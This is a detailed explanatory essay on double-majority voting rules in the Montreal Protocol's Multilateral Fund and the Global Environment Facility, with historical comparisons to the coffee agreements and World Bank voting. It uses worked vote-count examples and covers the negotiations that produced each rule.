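# Double-Majority Voting in the Montreal Protocol Multilateral Fund and the Global Environment Facility, and Its Use for AI Agreements

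## Background: How international bodies share votes between rich and poor states

Under double-majority voting, a decision must pass two separate tests of support. Two environmental funds use it. The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol pays for developing countries to give up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and its formal votes need a majority in each of two groups of states. The Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays for projects on biodiversity, climate change and other environmental problems, and its formal votes need support from 60 percent of participating countries and from countries that provide 60 percent of total contributions.

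The voting rules of the Multilateral Fund and the Global Environment Facility address the same problem. Each fund needs donor states to pay into it and recipient states, which are eligible for its money, to carry out the work, but neither group has to join. If recipients can outvote donors, the donors may keep their money, and recipients may decline to cooperate if the reverse is true.

### One vote per state, or votes by money

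Most treaty bodies give each member state one vote (Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love, *Voting rights in treaties*, 2024), as does the United Nations General Assembly. The justification is the sovereign equality of states. Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, then head of UNESCO, argued in 1978 that states should relate to one another as equals, just as the richest and poorest citizens have the same vote within a country.

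In *Voting in International Economic Organizations* (1980), the legal scholar Stephen Zamora noted a reply to this argument: if people are equal, a populous state should have more votes than a small one. That does not explain why a wealthy state should have more votes than a poor state with the same population. Zamora's explanation was that governments gradually came to accept such distinctions because international bodies would not function without them.

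The World Bank gives each member some basic votes, the same number for all, and further votes in proportion to its share of the Bank's capital. The articles of the International Development Association, the Bank's affiliate for the poorest countries, set out a simple version of this formula, with 500 votes for each member plus one for every $5,000 subscribed. A state that subscribed $1 million would have 700 votes, and one that subscribed $100 million would have 20,500.

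Developing countries complain that this model leaves them underrepresented, that lending favours governments on good terms with the creditors, and that the loans carry counterproductive conditions. These complaints appear in Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal literature review by a research organisation. In 1966, developing countries used their majority in the General Assembly to create a UN Capital Development Fund, a lending body they would control. By Zamora's account, the fund failed in part because developed countries disliked the proposed voting structure and withheld their support.

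The two models can produce opposite results. Suppose a fund has ten members. Four are donors, which contribute $50 million, $25 million, $15 million and $10 million, and six are recipients, which contribute nothing. The recipients propose that the fund pay the running costs of new factories as well as the cost of equipment, and the smallest donor agrees. With one vote per state and a simple majority, the proposal passes by seven votes to three. With votes in proportion to contributions, it fails because its supporters contribute only $10 million of the $100 million. If the three largest donors propose stricter conditions on grants and nobody else agrees, their proposal fails with one vote per state but passes with votes in proportion to contributions.

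### Consensus, formal votes and blocking minorities

International economic bodies usually decide by consensus and rarely count votes. Under consensus, a decision passes without a vote if no member presses an objection far enough to stop it. If consensus fails, the body may hold a formal vote, in which votes are counted.

Zamora described consensus as a type of informal unanimity, since a single dissenter can force a vote. The dissenter may lose that vote, however, whereas under a strict unanimity rule a single objection blocks the decision. Members therefore negotiate with the likely result of a vote in mind, so the formal voting rule affects the bargain even if nobody invokes it.

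In such a negotiation, a member most needs to know whether it belongs to a blocking minority, the smallest set of members whose refusal prevents a decision. If each state in the ten-state fund has one vote and decisions need a simple majority, any five states can block. If votes are proportional to contributions, the largest donor can block alone, because the other nine members together hold exactly half of the votes and a decision needs more than half.

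States with enough votes to win often refrain from using them. McIntyre, whom Zamora quoted, observed in 1954 that an agency that relies on governments to implement its decisions gains little by forcing through a disputed measure by weighted vote. An outvoted government can simply decline to carry out the measure. This is one reason recipients' consent matters even in a body where donors hold most of the votes.

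### Separate groups, or one electorate counted twice

A concurrent majority is a double majority in which each of two or more groups of states must approve. Zamora counted it among the ways organisations account for inequality between states. Other ways include weighted votes and reserved seats on executive bodies. In Forethought's summary of his scheme, concurrent majorities belong with special majorities, the stricter thresholds that organisations use for certain decisions. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes call a similar arrangement "cameralism", by analogy with a two-chamber parliament.

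The GEF's rule, a double weighted majority, keeps all states in one electorate and counts their support both by number of countries and by size of contributions. The World Bank group had similar rules. According to Forethought, amending the charter of the International Development Association requires the support of three-fifths of the members, holding four-fifths of the voting power. Gould (2016) notes that the political scientist Ngaire Woods later proposed double majorities of voting power and membership as a reform of international organisations.

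The two kinds of double majority can give different results, as the table shows for the ten-state fund. In this example, a concurrent majority requires more than half of the donors and more than half of the recipients, with one vote per state. A double weighted majority requires 60 percent of all states, and those in favor must also contribute 60 percent of all the money.

| States in favour | Share of states | Share of money | Concurrent majority | Double weighted majority |
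|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six recipients and the smallest donor | 70% | 10% | Fails: one donor of four | Fails on money |
| Six recipients and the two largest donors | 80% | 75% | Fails: two donors of four | Passes |
| Four recipients and the three smallest donors | 70% | 50% | Passes | Fails on money |
| Two recipients and all four donors | 60% | 100% | Fails: two recipients of six | Passes |

Small donors have more influence under the concurrent majority because each donor has an equal vote within its group. The double weighted majority favours the largest donor, which in this example can block a decision alone.

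The last row matters more for recipients, because the four donors need only two of them to carry the double weighted vote against the other four. The protection recipients get from a count by countries depends on how many recipients there are. With twelve recipients instead of six, the four donors would need six of them to reach 60 percent of the states. Under a concurrent majority, recipients keep their collective veto however few they are, but somebody has to decide which states belong in which group.

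### Exporters and importers in the coffee agreements

Long before the environmental funds existed, governments used concurrent majorities in commodity agreements, which are treaties between producing and consuming countries that aim to steady the market for a single good. One well-documented case is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which was meant to support prices by limiting how much coffee each producer could export. Almost all of the producers were poor countries that relied on coffee for foreign exchange, while the United States alone took half of the world's imports.

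The *International Coffee Agreement, 1962* (United Nations, 1963) gave 1,000 votes to the exporting members together and 1,000 to the importing members together. Within each group, every member had up to five basic votes. Exporters shared their remaining votes according to their export quotas, and importers according to their average imports over three years. No member could hold more than 400 votes. An ordinary decision needed a "distributed simple majority vote", which meant a majority of the votes cast by exporters and a majority of the votes cast by importers, "counted separately". The most important decisions, including the annual quotas, generally needed a two-thirds majority in each group.

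The coffee rule was thus a concurrent majority with weighted votes inside each group. Bilder, a US State Department lawyer, had chaired the legal and drafting group at the negotiating conference. He wrote in *The International Coffee Agreement* that the formula was meant to give importers and exporters equal weight and to recognise differences in economic importance, while limiting the biggest countries' power to dominate.

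That last aim was hard to meet because, when all the votes in a group are cast, 334 out of 1,000 are enough to prevent a two-thirds majority. The US Senate Finance Committee's *Coffee* (1965) lists 400 votes for the United States among the importers and 356 for Brazil among the exporters. The committee assured the Senate that the United States had enough votes to prevent actions against its interests.

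The assurance was too strong, because the treaty allowed repeat votes. If three or fewer members of one group had defeated a proposal, the Coffee Council, the organisation's governing body, could vote again within 48 hours. If two or fewer then defeated it, the Council could hold a third vote within 24 hours. On the third vote, the proposal passed even if a single exporter or a single importer opposed it, so the United States needed at least one other importer to block a proposal. Bilder wrote that the negotiators designed this procedure to rule out a veto by the United States or Brazil.

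The value of a veto also depended on what would happen if no decision passed. Without an agreed annual quota, exports would be unlimited, so importers could reject a quota they thought too low and leave producers without price support. Once the Council had set the quota for the year, exporters had the advantage, because they could block an increase and keep the lower quota in place.

Frost and drought in Brazil tested the coffee agreement's voting rules in 1963. Prices rose, and in November a proposal to increase the annual quota by 2.25 percent fell short by 25 votes. In February 1964 the Council raised the quota by 5 percent. Under Secretary of State George Ball told the Senate Finance Committee that the producers had acted responsibly. Five senators who opposed the agreement said the Council had acted only after Congress threatened to withhold legislation that the United States needed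 in order to take part fully. They also complained about an effect that a concurrent majority has on a large member. The United States drank half of the world's coffee but had one-fifth of the votes, they said, and it still had to persuade two-thirds of the producers to accept a loss.

The rule has survived, although the organisation no longer sets export quotas. Under the 2007 agreement, attached to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 16 June 2008 on the signing and conclusion* (2008), members are to seek consensus first. If they fail, a decision needs 70 percent of the exporters' votes and 70 percent of the importers' votes. The next agreement, published in the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *International Coffee Agreement 2022* (2024), keeps those thresholds but has no third vote to overcome a lone opponent. A member may hold any share below two-thirds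 of its group's votes, and slightly more than 30 percent is enough to block a decision, so one large member can again have a veto. According to the International Coffee Organization's *Procedures for membership of the International Coffee Agreement 2022* (2025), the Coffee Council has extended the 2007 agreement to 1 February 2028 to give governments time to join the new one.

### The push for voting by blocs

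Coffee exporters and importers are functional groups, since a country belongs to one or the other because of what it trades. In the 1960s and 1970s developing countries pressed for formal voting by political blocs. According to Forethought's summary of Zamora's history, the first organisation to adopt it was the UN Conference on Trade and Development, set up in 1964. In 1976 the Group of 77, the developing countries' caucus at the UN, also called for voting reform in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank to give its members more weight.

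The International Fund for Agricultural Development, founded in the same year, was a partial success for the campaign. Developing countries had asked for one vote per state and, when they did not get it, declared that they would "continue to fight" for it elsewhere. The founders instead divided the members into developed countries, oil exporters and other developing countries, with 600 votes for each category. According to Zamora's figures, the other developing countries had pledged about $9 million of roughly $1 billion, less than 1 percent, but held a third of the votes.

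African governments reached a similar settlement. They had excluded non-African states from the African Development Bank to avoid political interference, and the bank then struggled to raise private capital. In 1973 it set up a separate African Development Fund, in which the bank's members together held 1,000 votes and the contributing developed countries together held another 1,000. Zamora suspected that the donors accepted equality because their contributions were relatively small and the fund would not greatly affect their economies. If that is right, the example is weak evidence of what donors would accept when the sums are large.

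An equal division of votes also protects each side less than a concurrent majority does. If a body counts all votes together and decides by simple majority, a united group with half the votes needs only one more from the other side. Under a concurrent majority, the group needs most of the other side's votes.

Governments had the same disagreement when they negotiated the ozone fund, which they agreed to create in 1990. According to Jakobeit (2004), in *Enhancing the Voice of Developing Countries in the World Bank*, developed countries favoured the World Bank's model, developing countries favoured the UN's, and neither side got its way.

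## 1987–1992: Separate majorities in the ozone treaty and its fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its parties to cut their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans, foams and solvents. It also required them to freeze their use of halons, which put out fires. Both groups of chemicals destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that absorbs harmful ultraviolet radiation.

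From the start, the treaty used a double majority that counted both the states in favour and the quantity of chemicals they consumed. In London in June 1990, the parties replaced the consumption requirement with separate majorities of developing countries and of all other countries, and adopted the same rule for the new Multilateral Fund.

### Votes weighted by chemical consumption

The negotiators of 1987 expected the science to change, so they let the parties revise the size and timing of the cuts by a procedure called adjustment. Under Article 2(9), the parties had to seek consensus first. If that failed, two-thirds of the parties present and voting could adopt an adjustment, provided they accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal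 Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) prints the original wording beside the text that replaced it.

An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, so the voting rule matters a great deal to a reluctant government. Gallagher (1992), in *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law*, noted that this departs from what lawyers commonly take to be the customary rule, under which a treaty changes only with the consent of all its parties. President Reagan had objected to a similar provision in the Law of the Sea Convention in 1982 because it could bind the United States without the Senate's approval. Adding a new chemical to the ozone treaty, by contrast, now requires an amendment, which binds only the states that accept it.

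The 1987 rule favoured the countries that used the most ozone-depleting substances. By Gallagher's figures, developing countries had more than 75 percent of the world's people but less than 16 percent of consumption. Even if all of them had joined and voted together, they would have fallen far short of half of consumption, which industrialised countries could reach without them. The GEF later adopted a rule with a similar structure that counted financial contributions instead of consumption.

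The treaty was harder to relax than to tighten. The original text, reprinted in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), scheduled a cut in CFCs to half of 1986 levels. The parties could cancel that cut only with a two-thirds majority representing at least two-thirds of consumption.

Developing countries had some power through numbers. In May 1990 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) circulated a proposal for the coming meeting, *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism*, which listed 30 developed and 26 developing countries among the parties. If all 56 voted, an adjustment needed 38 votes, so any 19 countries could block it. The 26 developing countries could therefore stop an adjustment if they voted together, but the 30 developed countries needed only eight of their votes to impose one on the other 18.

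The consumption test at first favoured industrialised countries, but it would eventually have favoured developing countries instead. Under the timetable agreed in London, industrialised countries were to stop using the main CFCs by 2000, while most developing countries had ten more years. After 2000, developing countries would have accounted for nearly all the remaining legal consumption of those CFCs, so no adjustment could have won the support of countries representing half of total consumption without them. It is unclear whether this influenced the negotiators.

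### Why India and China stayed out

Many developing countries regarded the 1987 treaty as an obstacle to their growth. They had done little to damage the ozone layer, and joining the treaty meant giving up cheap and useful chemicals just as their own demand for refrigeration was rising. China's delegation publicly attacked the treaty as unfair at a conference in London in March 1989. The treaty allowed low-consuming developing countries to delay their cuts for ten years and included promises of help with new technology, but according to Gallagher, little had come of the promises by June 1990. CFCs were becoming scarcer and more expensive, and the substitutes were generally unavailable.

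The cost of complying was also uncertain. A study for India estimated that country's extra cost at about $1 billion between 1990 and 2010. UNEP's head estimated $2 billion to $10 billion or more for all developing countries over 10 to 18 years. Potential donors wanted further studies before they committed any money, and many developing countries saw this as a delaying tactic.

The large developing countries' leverage came from the ozone-depleting substances they might use in future. The Indian study projected that, without controls, India's use would double between 1990 and 1996 and reach four and a half times its 1990 level by 2010. Gallagher also cited an estimate that if each person in China used one more CFC aerosol can per year, the emissions from those cans alone would cancel out the reductions that the United States was making under the treaty.

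The treaty also put pressure on countries that stayed out. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties and, in later stages, products that contained them. From 1993, they also had to stop exporting CFCs to non-parties. A small country that bought its refrigerators and chemicals abroad stood to lose its supply. The threat was weaker against the eight developing countries that made their own CFCs, including India, China, Brazil and Mexico. A large producer with a large home market could wait for better terms.

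### What each side traded in London

Before the London meeting, the parties disagreed about whether to create a fund. In 1989 the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and West Germany argued for using existing aid programmes and institutions. The United States opposed a fund most firmly, apparently because it feared setting a precedent for larger and more expensive environmental problems. As late as May 1990, its delegation maintained that any money could come from the World Bank's existing resources and need not be additional to ordinary aid.

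By June most governments accepted a fund controlled by the treaty's parties, but they still disagreed about which institution should lead it. Donors wanted a substantial role for the World Bank, while some developing countries lobbied for a system run only by UNEP. The dispute was partly about whether voting should follow the World Bank's model or the UN's.

The parties settled on joint management by UNEP, the UN Development Programme and the World Bank, each of which would carry out part of the work. A 14-member Executive Committee, divided equally between developing countries and other parties, would supervise the three agencies and decide how to spend the money.

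UNEP's May draft already included a committee split equally between developed and developing countries, though its members would have been experts rather than states. For the fund's budget, however, the draft proposed a two-thirds vote of all the parties, with no separate majorities. Given the membership at the time, either group could still have blocked a budget, because the 30 developed states and the 26 developing countries each had more than the 19 votes needed.

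A plain two-thirds rule would have protected donors less and less as the fund attracted developing countries. At their first meeting, in 1989, the parties had decided to treat 130 countries as developing: the 126 members of the Group of 77, plus Albania, China, Mongolia and Namibia. If all of them had joined while the number of developed states stayed at 30, they would have made up 81 percent of the membership, more than the two-thirds needed to pass a decision. The text adopted in London in June 1990 also required separate majorities among developed and developing countries.

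Industrialised countries obtained a much stricter treaty, which now aimed to end the use of the main CFCs by 2000 and covered other chemicals such as carbon tetrachloride. They also had a better chance of bringing in India and China. Developing countries kept their ten-year delay and gained a fund to cover the agreed extra costs of compliance. The new voting rule also gave them a collective veto over the fund and future adjustments. The parties planned to enlarge the fund if large developing countries joined.

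India nearly held up the agreement because its delegation wanted a guarantee that developing countries would obtain the technology to manufacture substitutes themselves. UNEP's May draft would have made developing countries' obligations "subject to" financial help and technology transfer. The final text, published as UNEP's *Annex II* (1990), is weaker and acknowledges only that their capacity to comply will depend on both.

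A country that cannot comply because the help was inadequate may notify the other parties, who must consider the matter at their next meeting. Until then, they may not invoke the treaty's non-compliance procedures against that country. India interpreted this clause to mean that it could keep making CFCs if the technology did not arrive. The parties decide such cases under the new voting rule, so neither donors nor recipients can decide a complaint alone.

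According to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, the treaty had 71 parties by June 1991, including 13 developing countries that had joined since the London meeting. China joined that month and India in 1992.

*The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol* describes access to the fund as a major reason China ratified the protocol. Zhao and Ortolano, in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, also gave the fund a key role. They added that China wished to appear responsible and cooperative, and that the government agency in charge of the work wanted to expand its powers. It is hard to tell how much the voting rule itself mattered, because China could not get access to the fund without also accepting the rule.

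### The rule adopted in 1990

The parties must still try to reach consensus first. If they fail, a decision needs the support of two-thirds of all parties present and voting. It also needs a concurrent majority, meaning a majority of the voting developing countries with special status under Article 5 of the treaty and a majority of the other voting parties.

The rule applies to adjustments, the parties' decisions about the fund, and complaints about inadequate help. It came into force with the rest of the London Amendment on 10 August 1992, for the states that had ratified it. The Executive Committee has an almost identical rule.

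Each state's vote counts equally within its group. In UNEP's May draft, the United States was to provide 25 percent of the fund's assessed contributions and Liechtenstein 0.01 percent, yet each has one vote at a meeting of the parties. A large donor that opposes a proposal therefore needs allies among the smaller donors, as the United States did among the importers in the coffee agreement.

### Who belongs to the Article 5 group

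Because the rule counts two groups of states separately, a state's classification affects its voting power as well as its deadlines and access to money. Under the London text, an Article 5 party is a developing country whose consumption of the main CFCs and halons was below 0.3 kilograms per person per year when it joined, or at any later time until 1 January 1999. The treaty does not define "developing country", so the parties drew up a list.

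A country on the list could still exceed the consumption limit. In 1991 the parties temporarily placed Bahrain, Malta, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates outside the Article 5 group because their consumption was over the limit. Bahrain later moved back, and the Multilateral Fund lists it among the Article 5 members of the Executive Committee for 2025.

Some states have permanently left the Article 5 group, including Romania and Croatia, which asked to be removed around the time they joined the European Union. But the treaty has no income test, so a country does not lose its status by becoming rich. Kuwait is an Article 5 party, while Kazakhstan, where average incomes are much lower, is not. The labels "donor" and "recipient" are therefore only approximate.

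UNEP's May draft also provided that a member of the Executive Committee that changed groups would lose its seat at the end of the year and that its old group would choose a replacement. The terms of reference that the parties adopted, in UNEP's *Annex X*, omit this provision. The omission has limited importance because each group now selects its members every year.

### Votes in the Executive Committee

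The Executive Committee sets the fund's detailed policies and approves its larger projects. Each group selects seven members, and the meeting of the parties endorses them. UNEP's *Decision XXXVII/19* (2025) gives the membership for 2026:

| Article 5 parties | Other parties |
|---|---|
| Brazil | Australia |
| Cameroon | Austria |
| Cuba | Belgium |
| India | France |
| Kuwait | Japan |
| Lesotho | Kazakhstan |
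| Mexico | United States |

The chair alternates between the two groups each year, and the vice-chair comes from the other group. In 2026 Lesotho's representative is chair and Australia's is vice-chair. UNEP's *Executive Committee* describes the voting rule as a way to ensure that "neither donors nor recipients dominate" the fund.

If all 14 members vote, a decision needs a two-thirds majority of ten votes, including at least four from each group. Suppose the seven Article 5 members want to relax the conditions on grants, and Austria, Belgium and France agree. The proposal has ten votes but fails, because only three of the seven other parties support it. If Kazakhstan also agrees, it passes with 11 votes, even if the United States, Japan and Australia vote against it.

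A proposal with ten or more votes can fail only if its support consists of all seven members of one group and three of the other. Any other combination of ten or more votes includes at least four members of each group, which is a majority. Of the 1,471 combinations of members that reach ten or more votes, 35 consist of all seven Article 5 members and three of the others, and in another 35 the groups are reversed. The requirement for separate majorities thus excludes 70 combinations, or just under 5 percent.

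When everyone votes, most of the protection comes from the equal number of seats and the two-thirds threshold. Under a two-thirds rule alone, seven united members would still need three votes from the other group to pass a decision, and any five members could block it. Requiring separate majorities raises the three votes to four and lets four members of the same group block a decision. No single state has a veto, so the United States needs three allies from its own group, or four from anywhere on the Committee, to block one.

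Gallagher, who had advised Australia's youth delegation at the London meeting, welcomed the committee's equal representation as a departure from the weighted voting of the usual aid institutions.

### When members abstain

Abstentions make the separate majorities more important. In ordinary UN usage, members "present and voting" are those that vote for or against, so abstentions lower the number of votes a decision needs. The table shows what happens if all seven Article 5 members support a proposal while some of the other members abstain.

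| Other members voting | Total votes cast | Votes needed for two-thirds | Other members needed under two-thirds alone | Other members needed with separate majorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

If four of the seven non-Article 5 members abstain, the seven Article 5 members can reach two-thirds by themselves, and only the requirement for a majority of the non-Article 5 group stops them from deciding alone. The same applies to the non-Article 5 members if four Article 5 members abstain. Four members of either group can block a decision by voting against it, but if they abstain, two votes from the group's other three members are enough for its majority.

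The Committee's voting rule leaves some doubt about how abstentions count. For meetings of the parties, the treaty applies "present and voting" to each group separately. Rule 17 of the Committee's rules of procedure, in UNEP's *Annex VI*, requires a majority of the Article 5 parties and "a majority of the Parties not so operating present and voting". Read literally, the phrase applies only to the second group, so Article 5 members would need four votes out of seven however many of them abstained.

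Suppose four Article 5 members abstain and the other ten members of the Committee vote for a proposal. If the phrase covers both groups, the proposal passes, because all three Article 5 members that voted supported it. On the literal reading, it fails, because three is less than half of seven. Under that reading, only Article 5 members could block a decision by abstaining.

The treaty's clearer wording supports equal treatment, and the treaty prevails if the Committee's rules conflict with it. But the treaty's voting clause governs decisions by the parties as a whole, so it does not fully settle how the Committee should count votes. The parties later revised the Committee's terms of reference, but the version in UNEP's *Annex V* keeps the same ambiguous sentence. Rule 17 also does not cover a vote in which all seven members of a group abstain, leaving no majority.

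### Votes in the full meeting of the parties

In a full vote of the parties, Article 5 parties have about 148 of the 197 votes and the others have about 49. The treaty has 198 parties: 197 nations, by the Multilateral Fund's count, and the European Union. The Union may vote only in place of its member states, so it does not add a vote to the total.

The next table compares this membership with that of May 1990. For simplicity, it counts all 26 developing countries of that time as Article 5 parties, although a few exceeded the consumption limit. Its figures apply if every state votes.

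| | May 1990 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 parties | 26 | 148 |
| Other parties | 30 | 49 |
| Votes needed for two-thirds | 38 | 132 |
| *If all Article 5 parties agree, other parties needed:* | | |
| under two-thirds alone | 12 | 0 |
| with separate majorities | 16 | 25 |
| *If all other parties agree, Article 5 parties needed:* | | |
| under two-thirds alone | 8 | 83 |
| with separate majorities | 14 | 83 |

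In 1990, separate majorities gave both sides extra protection, and gave developing countries more of it than donors. Today, if every party votes, they give extra protection only to the donors' side. The developing countries, known as Article 5 parties, have 16 more votes than a two-thirds majority requires, so without the separate majorities they could tighten other countries' obligations or set the fund's budget alone. The 49 other parties need 83 Article 5 votes to reach two-thirds. A majority of Article 5 parties is only 75, so requiring one gives them no further protection.

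The separate majority of Article 5 parties could matter again if many of them stayed away or abstained. It would add protection if all 49 other parties voted but fewer than about 100 Article 5 parties did.

The voting rule protects donors as a group, as it does in the Executive Committee. Any 25 of the 49 other parties can block a decision, however little they contribute. All 27 European Union member states are in that group. If they vote together, they can veto an adjustment or a budget, or provide the group's majority even if the United States and Japan object.

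## 1991–1994: The Global Environment Facility counts both countries and contributions

The GEF began in 1991 as a three-year pilot programme that the World Bank largely ran. In March 1994 governments made it permanent and adopted the double weighted majority for its formal votes.

### The donors' pilot

The idea for the Global Environment Facility came from the French finance ministry. In September 1989 France offered 900 million francs over three years if the World Bank would set up a programme for environmental projects, and Germany quickly supported the offer. The Bank drafted the plan and led the negotiations, which ended in November 1990. *Restructuring the Global Environment Facility* (Sjoberg 1999) reports that nine of the 27 delegations at the final session came from developing countries, but that industrialised countries drove the process and most delegates came from finance ministries.

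The pilot had about $1 billion to spend on climate change, biodiversity, ozone depletion and international waters. It paid only the extra cost of making a project benefit the global environment. The World Bank, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and UNEP managed it together, but the Bank had the strongest position because it held the money, administered the facility and handled the investment projects, which the founders expected to make up most of the work.

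A state that wanted a say in decisions had to contribute at least 4 million special drawing rights (SDR), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, or about $5.6 million. The founders thought that if every participant paid something, the division between donors and recipients would matter less. But the minimum made it harder for poor countries to join, and participation grew after governments dropped it in December 1992.

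### Why developing countries wanted a different fund

Governments were meanwhile preparing for the UN Conference on Environment and Development, which met in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. The preparations involved many developing countries that had not helped design the pilot. They negotiated as a bloc, the Group of 77 and China, mainly through diplomats at the UN in New York who were used to one vote per country.

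In June 1991, 41 developing countries called for a separate "Green Fund" with equitable representation of developed and developing countries. It would pay to address problems that the new global treaties did not cover, such as water pollution, deforestation and the spread of deserts. They also wanted each new environmental treaty to have its own fund. Developing countries would be a majority of each treaty's parties, so they could control the spending.

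Many environmental groups objected to the World Bank's role because they had long criticised its environmental record. One of them, Probe International, compared the arrangement to asking "the fox to guard the chicken house". But when the US government hesitated to support the pilot, several American groups lobbied for it because it offered new money for the environment.

UNEP had doubts as well, although it was one of the three managing agencies. In April 1991 it prepared a paper on how to finance the planned biodiversity treaty. The paper described the GEF but did not list it as one of the two options UNEP considered feasible. One of these was a trust fund with an executive board similar to the ozone fund's. States would contribute to the trust fund according to the UN's scale of assessments.

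Donor governments rejected the Green Fund and resisted giving the treaties' parties control of the money. They were unwilling to put large sums into a body in which contributors were a minority.

### The conditions in the climate and biodiversity treaties

In February 1992 the GEF's participants considered extending the pilot for three to five years, modifying it gradually, or creating a fully independent institution. Only gradual change had solid support. In April they agreed that neither one vote per country nor votes allocated purely by contribution would be adequate, so the new rule would have to combine the two.

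In May 1992 the negotiators of the climate and biodiversity treaties chose the GEF to handle the money for both, but only on an interim basis and on condition that governments reformed it. The climate treaty called for the GEF to be "appropriately restructured" and opened to all states. The biodiversity treaty also called for a democratic and transparent system of governance.

These conditions gave developing countries leverage because they could use their majority among the treaties' parties to withhold permanent approval, while donors could withhold the money. The Group of 77 said its cooperation on reform depended on a large sum for the next funding period, and some donors said the sum depended on a satisfactory reform.

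Developing countries also had few alternatives. At Rio, leaders of rich countries had promised new money through several channels, including an extra environmental sum for the World Bank's International Development Association. By the end of 1992, only the GEF still seemed likely to provide any.

### The voting rules that governments rejected

Reform talks opened in Abidjan in December 1992. Most participants expected a governing body with 30 seats, half for developed and half for developing countries, but they had not decided how its members would vote. After the meeting, Malaysia's ambassador to the UN, Razali Ismail, briefed the Group of 77 and proposed that if consensus failed, decisions should follow the ozone fund's equal division between developed and developing countries.

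At the next meeting, in Rome in March 1993, the GEF's staff presented three options and simulated their effects. Developed countries preferred a system close to the World Bank's, in which each country had one total that combined an equal basic share with a share based on its contributions. The Group of 77 rejected votes by contribution and wanted a simple or larger majority of countries. Some of its members also complained that none of the options gave enough weight to large developing countries. The meeting ended without agreement.

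The deadlock eased in Beijing in May, when developing countries shifted toward supporting a double majority. According to Sjoberg, they had concluded that weighting votes by contribution gave donors a reason to pay more, and that this could outweigh the disadvantages if the weighted votes did not dominate. The ozone fund's equal votes do not give donors this incentive.

| Proposed rule | Main supporters | Result |
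|---|---|---|
| One vote per country | Group of 77, until May 1993 | Dropped |
| Equal division, as in the ozone fund | Malaysia | Not adopted |
| One total per country, combining basic votes and votes by contribution | Developed countries; European governments still preferred it in May 1993 | Dropped |
| Double majority of countries and contributions | Group of 77, from May 1993 | Adopted in 1994 |

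Governments also disagreed about whether the GEF should remain legally part of the World Bank. Japan said it could not legally make regular contributions to an independent institution. The Group of 77 wanted governments to create an independent institution by their own resolution. The governments compromised on a founding document, the Instrument, which the participating governments would accept and the World Bank, UNDP and UNEP would then adopt.

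### The Geneva bargain

By December 1993, when the participants met in Cartagena, Colombia, they had agreed on a double majority but not on its threshold. The Group of 77 wanted a simple majority of both countries and contributions, while developed countries proposed between 60 and 75 percent. They also disagreed about how many seats the Council should have, who should chair its meetings and how often the Assembly of all participants should meet.

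The participants negotiated these four questions as a package. Developed countries first offered a Council of 30 seats, chaired by the GEF's chief executive. Developing countries refused because they wanted a majority of the seats and wanted the Council to elect its chair from among its own members. Sjoberg interviewed 20 participants and heard several versions of what happened next. In the most common one, developed countries offered either 32 seats with the chief executive as chair or 31 seats with two chairs. The French government then told its delegate overnight that the concessions had gone too far. France and Germany could not promise their intended contributions, and the meeting collapsed.

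In Geneva in March 1994, the Group of 77 chose Rabah Hadid of Algeria as its sole negotiator, and the developed countries chose Robert Ainscow of the United Kingdom. After a day and a half without progress, the two asked the GEF's chairman, Mohamed El-Ashry, for a compromise. He suggested a Council of 32 seats, two chairs and a 60 percent threshold. This threshold was at the bottom of the developed countries' range, although he noted the argument that a higher one would encourage consensus.

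Both sides accepted the main points, and donors pledged about $2 billion. GEF's *Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2011) records that representatives of 73 states accepted the agreement, which took effect on 7 July 1994.

### Thirty-two seats, but votes by country

The Council has 16 members from developing countries, 14 from developed countries, and two from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Each member represents a constituency of one or more countries. Countries that receive GEF money make up 18 of the constituencies, and the other 14 consist mainly of non-recipients.

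Developing countries had bargained hard for half the seats, but the number of seats does not affect the result of a formal vote. Under the Instrument, as reprinted in GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023), each Council member casts the votes of every country in their constituency. In the count by countries, a member representing 12 countries therefore casts 12 votes.

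A member may also split the constituency's votes. If seven of the 12 countries support a proposal, three oppose it and two abstain, the member can report that split, and only the contributions of the seven count in favour. Even a small country can therefore have its own position recorded when most of its constituency disagrees.

Seats matter more for the quorum, which is two-thirds of the Council's members, or 22 of 32. The 18 members for recipient constituencies therefore cannot hold a meeting without at least four of the others, and any 11 members can prevent a quorum by staying away.

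### What it takes to pass or block a decision

The voting rule, originally in paragraph 25 of the Instrument and now in paragraph 26, requires a 60 percent majority both by countries and by contributions. The GEF has 186 participants, so at least 112 must approve a decision, and any 75 can block it. A financial report by GEF (2025) counts 182 countries, which would lower those numbers to 110 and 73.

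Africa's 54 countries, for example, need at least 21 others to block a decision by number of countries. Donors that have provided more than 40 percent of contributions can also block a decision, however few they are.

The 1994 pledges give an idea of which donors could form such a minority. The United States pledged $430 million, Japan slightly less, Germany $240 million and France $143 million. Measured against a total of $2 billion, the American share was 21.5 percent, the German share 12 percent and the French share about 7 percent. If these pledges alone had determined the weights, no single donor could have blocked a decision, but two pairings or groups of the largest donors could have done so:

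- the United States and Japan, with just over 40 percent together
- the United States, Germany and France, with about 41 percent together.

The actual weights in 1994 also counted contributions to the pilot, and European governments felt they had given more than their share of those. The European countries' weights were therefore probably somewhat larger than these figures. Later rounds of contributions have changed the shares, but the threshold is still more than 40 percent.

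### How the country count protects recipients

Recipient countries are so numerous that the GEF's count by countries protects them nearly as well as a separate majority of recipients would, though GEF decisions do not require one.

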